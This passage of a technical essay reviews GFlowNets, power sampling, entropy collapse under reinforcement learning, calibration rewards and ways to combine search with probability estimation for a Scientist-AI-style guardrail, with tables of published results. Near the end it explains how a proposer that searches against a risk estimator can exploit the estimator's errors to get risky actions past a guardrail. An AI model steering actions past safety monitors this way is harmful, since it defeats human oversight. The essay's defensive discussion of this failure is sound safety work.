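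Karan and Du drew their samples with Metropolis–Hastings, the method that Bengio and colleagues compared with a GFlowNet on the grid. Here the algorithm starts with a draft, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the change. If the model wrote the new ending at its normal temperature, the chance of acceptance would be the cube of the ratio of the new ending's probability to the old one's, capped at 1. One of the four powers cancels because the model already proposes probable endings more often. The algorithm would therefore accept an ending half as probable as the old one an eighth of the time.

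Karan and Du generated each text in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten attempted rewrites per block. For the reasoning tasks, they drew the proposals at a temperature of 1/4 and adjusted the acceptance rule to match. They compared the results with those of a model trained on mathematics problems with GRPO, the reward-maximizing method. The benchmarks were MATH500 for mathematics, HumanEval for programming, GPQA for science, and AlpacaEval 2.0 for general helpfulness, which is judged by another language model.

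| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Unsharpened | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% | 1.61 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% | 2.09 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% | 2.88 |
| | GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% | 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unsharpened | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% | 7.05 |
| | Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% | 5.29 |
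| | Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% | 8.59 |
| | GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% | 7.62 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Unsharpened | 40.0% | 21.3% | 27.3% | 14.82 |
| | Low temperature | 47.8% | 58.5% | 29.3% | 18.15 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8% | 73.2% | 36.4% | 17.65 |
| | GRPO | 40.6% | 13.4% | 35.9% | 16.74 |

On MATH500, GRPO led power sampling by three to four points for the two Qwen models. Power sampling led on programming, which GRPO had not trained on. Its largest lead, almost 60 points for Phi, is weak evidence for power sampling because GRPO training had made that model worse at programming. Ordinary low-temperature sampling already gives most of the gain on MATH500 in all three models.

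However, Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates almost nine times as many tokens as a normal answer. *Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same distribution with a method that keeps many drafts at once. It matched or beat the original sampler in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and ran 7 to 40 times faster.

Power sampling helps less on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it with the same exponent to Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME competition problems. On the 2025 problems, power sampling scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for standard sampling and 13.3% for always choosing the most probable next token. On 90 older problems, it scored 10.0%, the same as standard sampling. The share of outputs without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition almost doubled. Evidently, outputs with high probability under a language model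 are not always well reasoned.

Karan and Du report that power sampling preserves variety in the model's solutions. With many attempts per problem, it solved more of MATH500 than GRPO did and about as much as the unsharpened model. Some of this variety may remain because the sampler has not reached its target distribution. If one solution is 100 times as probable as another, the target makes it 100 million times as probable, and ten rewrites per block may be too few to produce such a concentrated distribution. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the sampler moves slowly because it picks positions evenly along the text, while the choices that matter cluster at a few uncertain points.

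Sharpening can also raise a score without adding knowledge. Suppose a model gives three answers calibrated probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If it draws one answer at random, it is right 46% of the time. At β = 4, it draws the first answer 94% of the time and is right 58% of the time. But a user who picks the most probable answer from the untempered distribution is right 60% of the time, and still knows that the answer has a 40% chance of being wrong. For questions with short answers, taking the most common answer among many untempered samples would find the most probable one. The main comparison by Karan and Du does not include this method.

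Power sampling therefore supports the idea that sharpness helps when a model must produce one good answer. It is weaker evidence about posteriors, because it sharpens the probability that a model would write a given text, and a model can be more likely to write a familiar mistake than an unusual but correct argument. Sharpening even a true posterior over reasoning paths could change which answer is most probable, as in the earlier example with six explanations for "yes".

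### Falling entropy and rising reward

Reinforcement learning sharpens a language model during training. Researchers track this through entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured it in 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and programming. Without measures to preserve entropy, benchmark performance R followed the entropy H closely:

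R = −a × exp(H) + b

The values of a and b depend on the model and the data. With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, performance rises from 16% at H = 1 to 37% at H = 0.5, and reaches its maximum of 50% at H = 0. Cui and colleagues conclude that the model gains reward by losing entropy, and stops improving when no entropy is left. In runs of 2,400 steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 steps.

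They trace the fall in entropy to how these algorithms update a model. When a token that is already probable leads to a good result, the update makes it more probable and reduces entropy, whereas a good result from a rare token increases entropy. Probable tokens lead to good results more often, so entropy keeps falling. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-preserving reinforcement learning*, also show that many of these algorithms naturally reduce entropy during training.

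Results from the researchers' own method, KL-Cov, show that the formula describes runs without intervention and does not limit what a model with more entropy can achieve. KL-Cov penalizes changes to the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of a training library, reports that KL-Cov kept more than ten times as much entropy as ordinary GRPO once GRPO's entropy had levelled off. KL-Cov also had a higher average score over seven mathematics benchmarks, at 40.6% against 38.6% for the 7B model and 52.2% against 45.8% for the 32B model.

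Later work questions whether entropy causes the changes in performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some researchers improved performance by deliberately reducing entropy and others by preserving it. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) varied the limits on each update and found that performance suffered both when entropy collapsed and when it grew too large. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes one run in which entropy was preserved but not used productively, and others in which low entropy reflected useful sharpening. A close fit between entropy and performance is weak evidence that one causes the other, because both change quickly at first and then level off.

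These runs, like GRPO in the GFlowRL comparison, used no KL penalty, so some loss of entropy is expected. The target distribution of a GFlowNet with finite β has a definite entropy, so a developer can ask whether the model has become sharper than intended.

Average entropy per token is also a poor measure of uncertainty about answers. Suppose one token determines which of two opposite conclusions a model reaches, and the model is certain about the other 999. Its average entropy is only about 0.0007, even if both conclusions are equally likely. Average entropy can also be high for a model that varies its wording at every token but always reaches the same answer.

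### Calibration after reinforcement learning

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers record a model's answer and confidence for each question, then group the answers by confidence, such as 80% to 90%. The ECE is the average absolute difference between each group's mean confidence and its share of correct answers, weighted by group size. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and 60 are right, its ECE is 0.30.

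A low ECE does not make the confidences useful. If the same model gave every answer a confidence of 60%, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could tell which answers to trust.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B before and after reinforcement learning. They trained one set of models on mathematics and another on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from HotpotQA, so that the model often lacked the information to be sure. The ordinary reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

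| Training task and reward | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
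| Mathematics, correctness and calibration | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on HotpotQA reduced the ECE on that task and increased it on others. The ECE on HotpotQA fell because accuracy rose closer to the model's confidence, not because the model learned to judge its own answers. Its scores there are what we would expect from a model that is almost always 100% confident and is wrong 37% of the time, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance. On the other tasks, accuracy barely changed, so the extra confidence made calibration worse.

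*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links this problem to sharpening. In its experiments, models whose entropy collapsed more severely were also worse calibrated. This is a correlation, and the results with a calibration reward show that training can change a model's stated confidence separately.

### Rewards based on proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to someone who states the true probability. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 50% gives 0.25 and stating 100% gives 0.30.

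Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score from the usual reward. For an answer given with confidence q, the reward is

correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence is q = p, and the expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This increases with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Some other proper scoring rules lack this property. With a logarithmic score, the penalties are so large that a model would do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with zero confidence, than by giving one with a 50% chance of being right.

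On the training tasks, the new reward largely restored calibration while lowering accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points on HotpotQA and 0.2 in mathematics. On other tasks, the ECE was roughly half that of ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy there was 2.3 points higher after training on HotpotQA and 1.6 points lower after training on mathematics. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced the ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

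Damani and colleagues acknowledge that an ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 on unfamiliar tasks is still high. Their models also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right, had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on other tasks. The classifier left the ordinary model's answers unchanged but required a second large model.

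The best policy under the calibration reward always gives its most probable answer, as a maximizer would, and still states a calibrated probability for it. A system can therefore concentrate on its top answer, as a sampler does at high β, and remain calibrated if it reports its confidence separately. LawZero's Predictor is closer to such a system than to a sampler whose frequencies serve as probabilities.

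A GFlowNet does not get this separation automatically, and people can't recover its confidence from the probabilities of the final tokens. Damani and colleagues tried this with the ordinary model and got an expected calibration error of 0.36 on HotpotQA, because the model's reasoning had usually reached an answer before the final tokens. Their probabilities measure the model's confidence after one reasoning path, and other paths might have led to different answers.

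Training with the calibration reward also requires correct answers, which are scarce for theories about the world and for disasters that have never happened. Rare questions also have little effect on ECE. If a guardrail reported 0.07% instead of 10% for one question in every hundred, those errors would add at most about 0.001 to its ECE.

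## Experiments with methods that aim at both

GFlowNet developers can try to get both strong answers and correct probabilities, as Damani and colleagues do with their calibration reward. They can train one network for many reward exponents, make a trained sampler greedier, correct its samples afterwards, or use one model to search and another to estimate probabilities.

### One network for many exponents

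A temperature-conditional GFlowNet takes β as an input and learns Z as a function of β. For the three pairs of blocks, Z is 7 at β = 1 and 273 at β = 4. At each training step, the developer picks a β from a chosen range, collects some paths and applies the trajectory balance loss with R(x)^β as the reward. A user could then set β to 1 to sample from the posterior, or raise it to search for high-reward objects.

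This works only if one network can learn all of these distributions. *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* proves a flow continuity theorem that makes this plausible. If every object's reward changes gradually to a new value, the flows can also change gradually. The proof multiplies the old flow on each path by the ratio of its object's new reward to the old reward. At β = 1, for example, each of the two paths to AB carries 1 litre. At β = 1.1, AB's reward rises from 2 to 2.14, so each path carries 1.07 litres. Neural networks can approximate continuous functions, so a large enough network could represent the flows for a range of β.

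The theorem does not guarantee that training will find these flows, or that the network will be accurate at exponents outside its training range. Developers can partly check a network that learns Z(β). The slope of log Z(β) should equal the average log-reward of the samples at that β, and Z(0) should equal the number of objects, which developers can sometimes count. A network that fails is wrong somewhere, but one that misses a small region at every β could still nearly pass.

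### Scheduling on a proxy and on simulated hardware

*Robust Scheduling* applies the idea to scheduling a computer program across four devices. A schedule assigns each operation to a device and orders them. Its speedup is how many times faster the program runs than on one device, so it cannot exceed 4. Testing schedules on real hardware is slow, so the GFlowNet trains on a proxy, a simple formula that assumes data moves between devices instantly.

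The reward is exp((speedup − 4)/σ), where σ is the temperature, so 1/σ corresponds to β. The researchers trained at temperatures from 0.01 to 1 and sampled at 0.005, which is β = 200. At that temperature, a schedule with a speedup of 3.21 is about seven times as likely as one with a speedup of 3.20.

Instead of learning Z, the researchers penalized differences between the values of log Z that different paths imply, as Bartoldson and colleagues later did for language models. A learned Z would have had to depend on the program as well as on β. Log Z can range from tens to thousands between programs, and a bad estimate can reverse the direction of an update. For example, if the network's log-probability for a path is too high by 1 and the estimate of log Z is too low by 2, the update raises the path's probability further, as if it had been too low.

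On a program with 25 operations, lowering the sampling temperature shifted samples towards faster schedules, even at 0.005, which is outside the training range. Training only at a low temperature worked less well. On programs not seen in training, a network trained only at 0.01 found worse schedules than one trained only at 0.03, and a network trained on the whole temperature range and sampled at 0.01 did best.

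These comparisons used the proxy. The researchers tested the schedules on simulated hardware targets at only one temperature, 0.005. The first simulation changed the running times of the operations, the second limited how much data could move between devices, and the third delayed each transfer. The GFlowNet, PPO and a genetic algorithm each supplied 100 candidate schedules for one program, while list scheduling, a simple rule-based method, supplied one.

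| Method | Speedup on proxy | Changed running times | Limited bandwidth | High latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List scheduling | 3.23 | 2.75 | 1.02 | 1.74 |
| Genetic algorithm | 3.22 | 2.86 | 1.29 | 1.80 |
| PPO | 3.28 | 3.07 | 1.38 | 1.87 |
| GFlowNet | 3.21 | 3.05 | 1.78 | 2.11 |

PPO had the best proxy score, but the GFlowNet did clearly better on two of the three targets. Its schedules were also more varied, even at this very high β. The researchers did not compare the GFlowNet's sampling frequencies with the target distribution at any temperature.

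### Scaling the logits

Kim and colleagues found that networks which receive β as an ordinary input are hard to train, because each exponent requires logits of a different size. Their alternative, Logit-GFN, computes the logits without using β. A small second network converts β into a softmax temperature T, and the policy divides all its logits by T before turning them into probabilities. In the experiments, T fell towards zero as β rose, which concentrated probability on the actions with the largest logits.

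This method can be exact if construction takes one step, with the log-rewards as logits and T equal to 1/β. With more steps, a single T may not be enough. In the example with blocks and an even backward split, the odds between AB and BB from state B are 1 to 1 at β = 1, so their logits are equal. At β = 4 the correct odds are 8 to 1, but dividing equal logits by any T leaves the odds at 1 to 1. Kim and colleagues therefore also tested a version that feeds β into the main network as well.

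A stability test compared Logit-GFN with Layer-GFN, a network that receives β only as an ordinary input. Both were trained on β between 10 and 50, and their loss was measured at β = 5,000 on two tasks, designing short DNA and RNA sequences that bind to a target. Logit-GFN's loss stayed stable, Layer-GFN's was considerably less stable, and that of a network trained directly at β = 5,000 was extremely unstable.

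The true exponents were higher, because the code multiplies β by a constant that depends on the task. For DNA the constant is 3, so the test used an exponent of 15,000. At that exponent, a sequence with 99.9% of the top reward is less than a millionth as likely as the best one. Kim and colleagues also computed the loss on the model's own samples, so a model that always built the same mediocre sequence could have a loss near zero if its estimate of Z had adapted to that sequence.

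In the offline test, the training data for molecules and DNA came from the worse half of the known objects, and the RNA data were random sequences. When Kim and colleagues raised β far above the training range, Logit-GFN generated objects with higher rewards than those in the data. Networks each trained at a single high β did worse. Layer-GFN tended to return high-reward objects regardless of the requested β. That would be a serious fault in a posterior sampler, because a user could set β to 1 and still get samples too concentrated on high-reward objects.

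On four design tasks, Logit-GFN also found more modes than PPO, MARS and networks trained at a fixed β. These searches multiplied β by a task constant, giving reward exponents from about 3 to 30, so even β = 1 did not correspond to the raw reward.

### Distance from the target

These tests measured losses, rewards and modes, but Kim and colleagues also measured sampling error on two grids. They trained the conditional networks on β from 1 to 3 and trained a separate GFlowNet for each exponent. The table gives the average error per cell, in units of 0.00001, on a three-dimensional grid with 32,768 cells.

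| Method | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-GFN, β also in main network | 3.61 | 2.38 | 1.49 | 1.28 | 1.96 |
| Logit-GFN | 3.93 | 2.78 | 2.13 | 2.43 | 2.58 |
| Layer-GFN | 3.62 | 2.47 | 1.48 | 2.93 | 5.51 |
| Separate GFlowNet for each β | 3.69 | 2.48 | 5.36 | 5.37 | 5.36 |

The largest possible error on this scale is about 6.1, so the separate GFlowNets failed almost completely at β = 3 and above. On a four-dimensional grid, they failed at β = 4 and above. The conditional networks avoided this failure within their training range, and Logit-GFN also avoided it beyond that range.

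Chance alone makes the measured error larger when a fixed number of samples spreads over more cells, so the larger errors at β = 1 do not mean that the flatter target was harder to learn. With 10,000 samples and the base reward of 0.1 from the first GFlowNet paper, even an exact sampler would show an error of about 3.6 at β = 1 and 0.4 at β = 5. If Kim and colleagues used similar settings, the networks were close to exact at β = 1. In that case, an ordinary GFlowNet can sample the untempered distribution on this grid without the conditional design, which mainly helps at high β.

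Later work removed the effect of chance by calculating the network's probabilities exactly. In *Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets*, Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner (2026) trained one network over exponents from 0.5 to 8. Their artificial tasks imitate drug design for a protein that changes shape. Each candidate gets a score for every shape, and the reward emphasizes the worst scores. In some tasks, one bad score can disqualify a candidate.

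The main tests had up to 65,536 candidates. The network's error was between 0.37 and 2.7 times the error that a perfect sampler would show by chance in a finite sample. This range is for the whole family of targets, not for β = 1 alone. Half of the training candidates came from uniform draws over the whole space, which cover 65,536 candidates well but would rarely include a good candidate in a much larger space.

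Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested an untempered target on real data in *PhyloGFN*. Their model samples evolutionary trees with a reward equal to the likelihood of the observed genetic sequences times a prior on branch lengths. All tree shapes are equally likely under the prior, so the target is the Bayesian posterior. They varied the temperature during training to help the model explore, but the final target has β = 1.

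Zhou and colleagues report that the model estimates the total probability of the data about as well as leading methods, and estimates the posterior probability of suboptimal trees substantially better. The second result is more relevant to a Scientist AI. An exact comparison is impossible for large sets of trees, but the results are direct evidence that a GFlowNet can perform well without a high exponent.

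### Adding a greedy value estimate

*QGFN* (2024) trains a second network, Q, alongside the GFlowNet to predict the average reward that will follow each possible step. The paper gives an example with two doors. The left door leads to 100 objects with a reward of 1 each, and the right door leads to one object with a reward of 100. The total reward behind each door is the same, so a GFlowNet chooses each door half of the time. Q is 1 for the left door and 100 for the right, so an agent that greedily follows Q always chooses the right door.

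A setting p between 0 and 1 controls how much Q influences the samples. In the "p-greedy" version, the sampler takes the step with the highest Q value with probability p and otherwise follows the GFlowNet. The "p-quantile" version discards a fixed share of the steps, those with the lowest Q values, and "p-of-max" discards every step whose Q value is less than p times the highest. The user can change p after training, and setting p = 0 in the p-greedy version is the same as sampling from the GFlowNet alone.

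If construction takes one step, p-greedy sampling multiplies every object's probability by 1 − p, then adds p to the best object's probability. With rewards of 4, 2 and 1 and p = 0.4, the probabilities are 74%, 17% and 9%. The second object remains twice as likely as the third.

Building the pairs of blocks in two steps changes the probabilities of AA, AB and BB to about 73%, 22% and 5%. AB gains on BB because it is the better choice from state B. AA is 3.3 times as likely as AB, and AB is 4.3 times as likely as BB, so no single β produces this distribution. *QGFN* reports no satisfying general formula for the resulting distribution. The two versions that discard steps can also make some objects impossible to build, so the probability of a hypothesis could fall to zero.

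On a molecule task with about 10^100 possible objects, Q raised rewards considerably:

| Sampler | Average reward | Average similarity between molecules |
|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet, trajectory balance | 0.780 | 0.545 |
| Logit-GFN | 0.717 | 0.689 |
| QGFN, p-greedy | 0.950 | 0.551 |
| QGFN, p-quantile | 0.955 | 0.509 |
| QGFN, p-of-max | 0.969 | 0.514 |

Logit-GFN did worse here than the plain GFlowNet on both measures, unlike in the tests by Kim and colleagues. Their version of the task joined 6 blocks from a set of 18, while the *QGFN* version used up to 9 fragments from a set of 72 with many possible attachment points. The advantage of scaling the logits may therefore not extend to larger spaces.

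The researchers also attached a trained Q to an independently trained GFlowNet. With p-of-max, the average reward rose from 0.780 to 0.953, and the similarity stayed at 0.545. A developer could in principle train a GFlowNet at β = 1, use its own samples as the posterior, and use Q only to search. The main experiments do not test this combination, because their GFlowNets used exponents between 3 and 32 and the researchers measured rewards and variety. Training the second network also increased the total time for 10,000 training steps from 3 hours 25 minutes to 6 hours 20 minutes.

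### Reweighting tempered samples

A developer who already has a sampler at high β could try to correct its output by weighting the samples. If the sampler draws x with probability proportional to R(x)^β, giving each sample a weight of R(x)^(1−β) makes the weighted distribution proportional to R(x), because R^β × R^(1−β) = R. With unlimited samples from an exact sampler, the weighted average equals the posterior average at β = 1.

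With a realistic number of samples, the correction can fail badly. In the three-theory example, the theory that predicts harm has a posterior of 10% but appears only about once in 1,400 draws at β = 4, so each appearance must count 216 times as much as one of the leading theory. In 1,000 draws, there is a 48% chance that the harmful theory never appears, which makes the estimated risk zero. If it appears once, the estimate is about 13%, and if it appears twice, about 23%.

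Estimating the 10% risk with a standard error of one percentage point takes 900 draws at β = 1, about 112,000 reweighted draws at β = 4, and about 137 million at β = 8, where the harmful theory appears once in 1.7 million draws.

Developers often check reweighted samples by computing an effective sample size, the number of ordinary draws that would be equally informative, but this check may not reveal the problem either. If 1,000 draws at β = 4 contain 941 of the first theory, 59 of the second and none of the third, the effective sample size is about 420, which looks adequate even though the estimate has missed the whole risk.

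The formula also assumes that the sampler matches its target. One model in the first GFlowNet paper had an effective exponent of 5.8 instead of 10. Multiplying by R^(−9) would give it an exponent of −3.2, making the objects with the lowest reward the most probable. Dividing each reward by the network's probability of generating the object is safer. This corrects for a wrong exponent, but it cannot restore an object that never appears.

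Reweighting works better from a flat distribution to a sharper one, because the flat sampler already produces the objects that the sharper distribution weights most heavily. In molecular physics, *Temperature-Annealed Boltzmann Generators* (2025) trains a model at 1,200 K, then uses weighted samples to move it to lower temperatures in stages. *Scalable Inference-Time Annealing with Surrogate Likelihood Estimators* (2026) also starts from high-temperature simulations and approximates a colder distribution by narrowing the random noise from which the model builds its samples.

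A GFlowNet developer could likewise train at β = 1 and sharpen the distribution afterwards by reweighting samples. But reweighting would still not find rare objects, such as the ten good ones among a million poor ones in the earlier problem. Raising β in small steps and drawing new samples at each step reduces this difficulty.

### One model to propose, another to estimate

Developers can also use two separate models, one at high β to propose hypotheses and one at β = 1 to estimate how probable each hypothesis is, so that search frequencies no longer serve as probabilities. LawZero divides the work similarly between its Explainer and Predictor, though it does not specify a high β for the Explainer.

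The proposer can still miss a theory. If it finds only the first two theories in the three-theory example and the system rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, they become 67% and 33%, and the estimated risk is zero. An accurate Z at β = 1 would reveal the gap, because the two theories account for only 90% of the total. However, the error in log Z must be below about 0.1 to detect a missing 10%, and below about 0.01 to detect a missing 1%. If the estimator gives absolute probabilities, the system can leave them unscaled and treat the missing 10% cautiously as unexplained probability.

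The developer also has to train a second model that is accurate on unusual candidates. A high β makes the missing-theory problem worse. A proposer at moderate β, or one that avoids repeating earlier proposals, would cover more alternatives but search somewhat more slowly.

Another problem with searching against the estimator is that a proposer can find its errors. Suppose 1,000 possible actions each have a true risk of 10%. The estimator is right on average, but its log-odds have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Most of its estimates fall between 4% and 23%, but about eight fall below 1%. If these actions arrived at random, a guardrail with a 1% limit would wrongly allow fewer than one in a hundred. But if the proposer searches for actions with low estimated risk, it will offer those eight.

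An estimator can therefore be well calibrated on ordinary questions and badly calibrated on the questions that a search selects. An exact posterior has no such errors to exploit, but every trained network only approximates it. Developers could test calibration on the proposer's output, or use a second estimator that the search doesn't use. If the two estimators' errors were independent, each of the eight actions would have less than a 1% chance of also passing the second. Two networks trained on the same data would probably share some errors, so the protection would be weaker.

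The scheduling experiment shows the same kind of failure with a simple proxy. PPO's schedules had higher proxy scores than the GFlowNet's, but they lost more of their advantage under limited bandwidth and high latency, which the proxy does not model. Checking many varied candidates on the target reduced this loss. The final check, however, measured the speed of a schedule, not the probability of a hypothesis.

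No published test appears to pair a high-β proposer with a separate β = 1 estimator and measure the calibration of the combined system. Experiments give mixed evidence on a related design, in which the estimator also trains on objects the proposer finds. Before developing QGFN, its researchers trained a GFlowNet and a separate greedy agent on shared data. They hoped the agent would help the GFlowNet learn about high-reward objects, but it slowed training despite several attempts to fix the problem.

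When good candidates were rare, Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner's GFlowNet found 98.7% to 100% of the good regions if they added candidates it had not sampled to its training data. It found only 35% to 76% if they instead gave more weight to candidates it had already visited. A proposer is therefore more likely to help a β = 1 model by supplying hypotheses the model has missed than by repeatedly returning the same high-reward ones.
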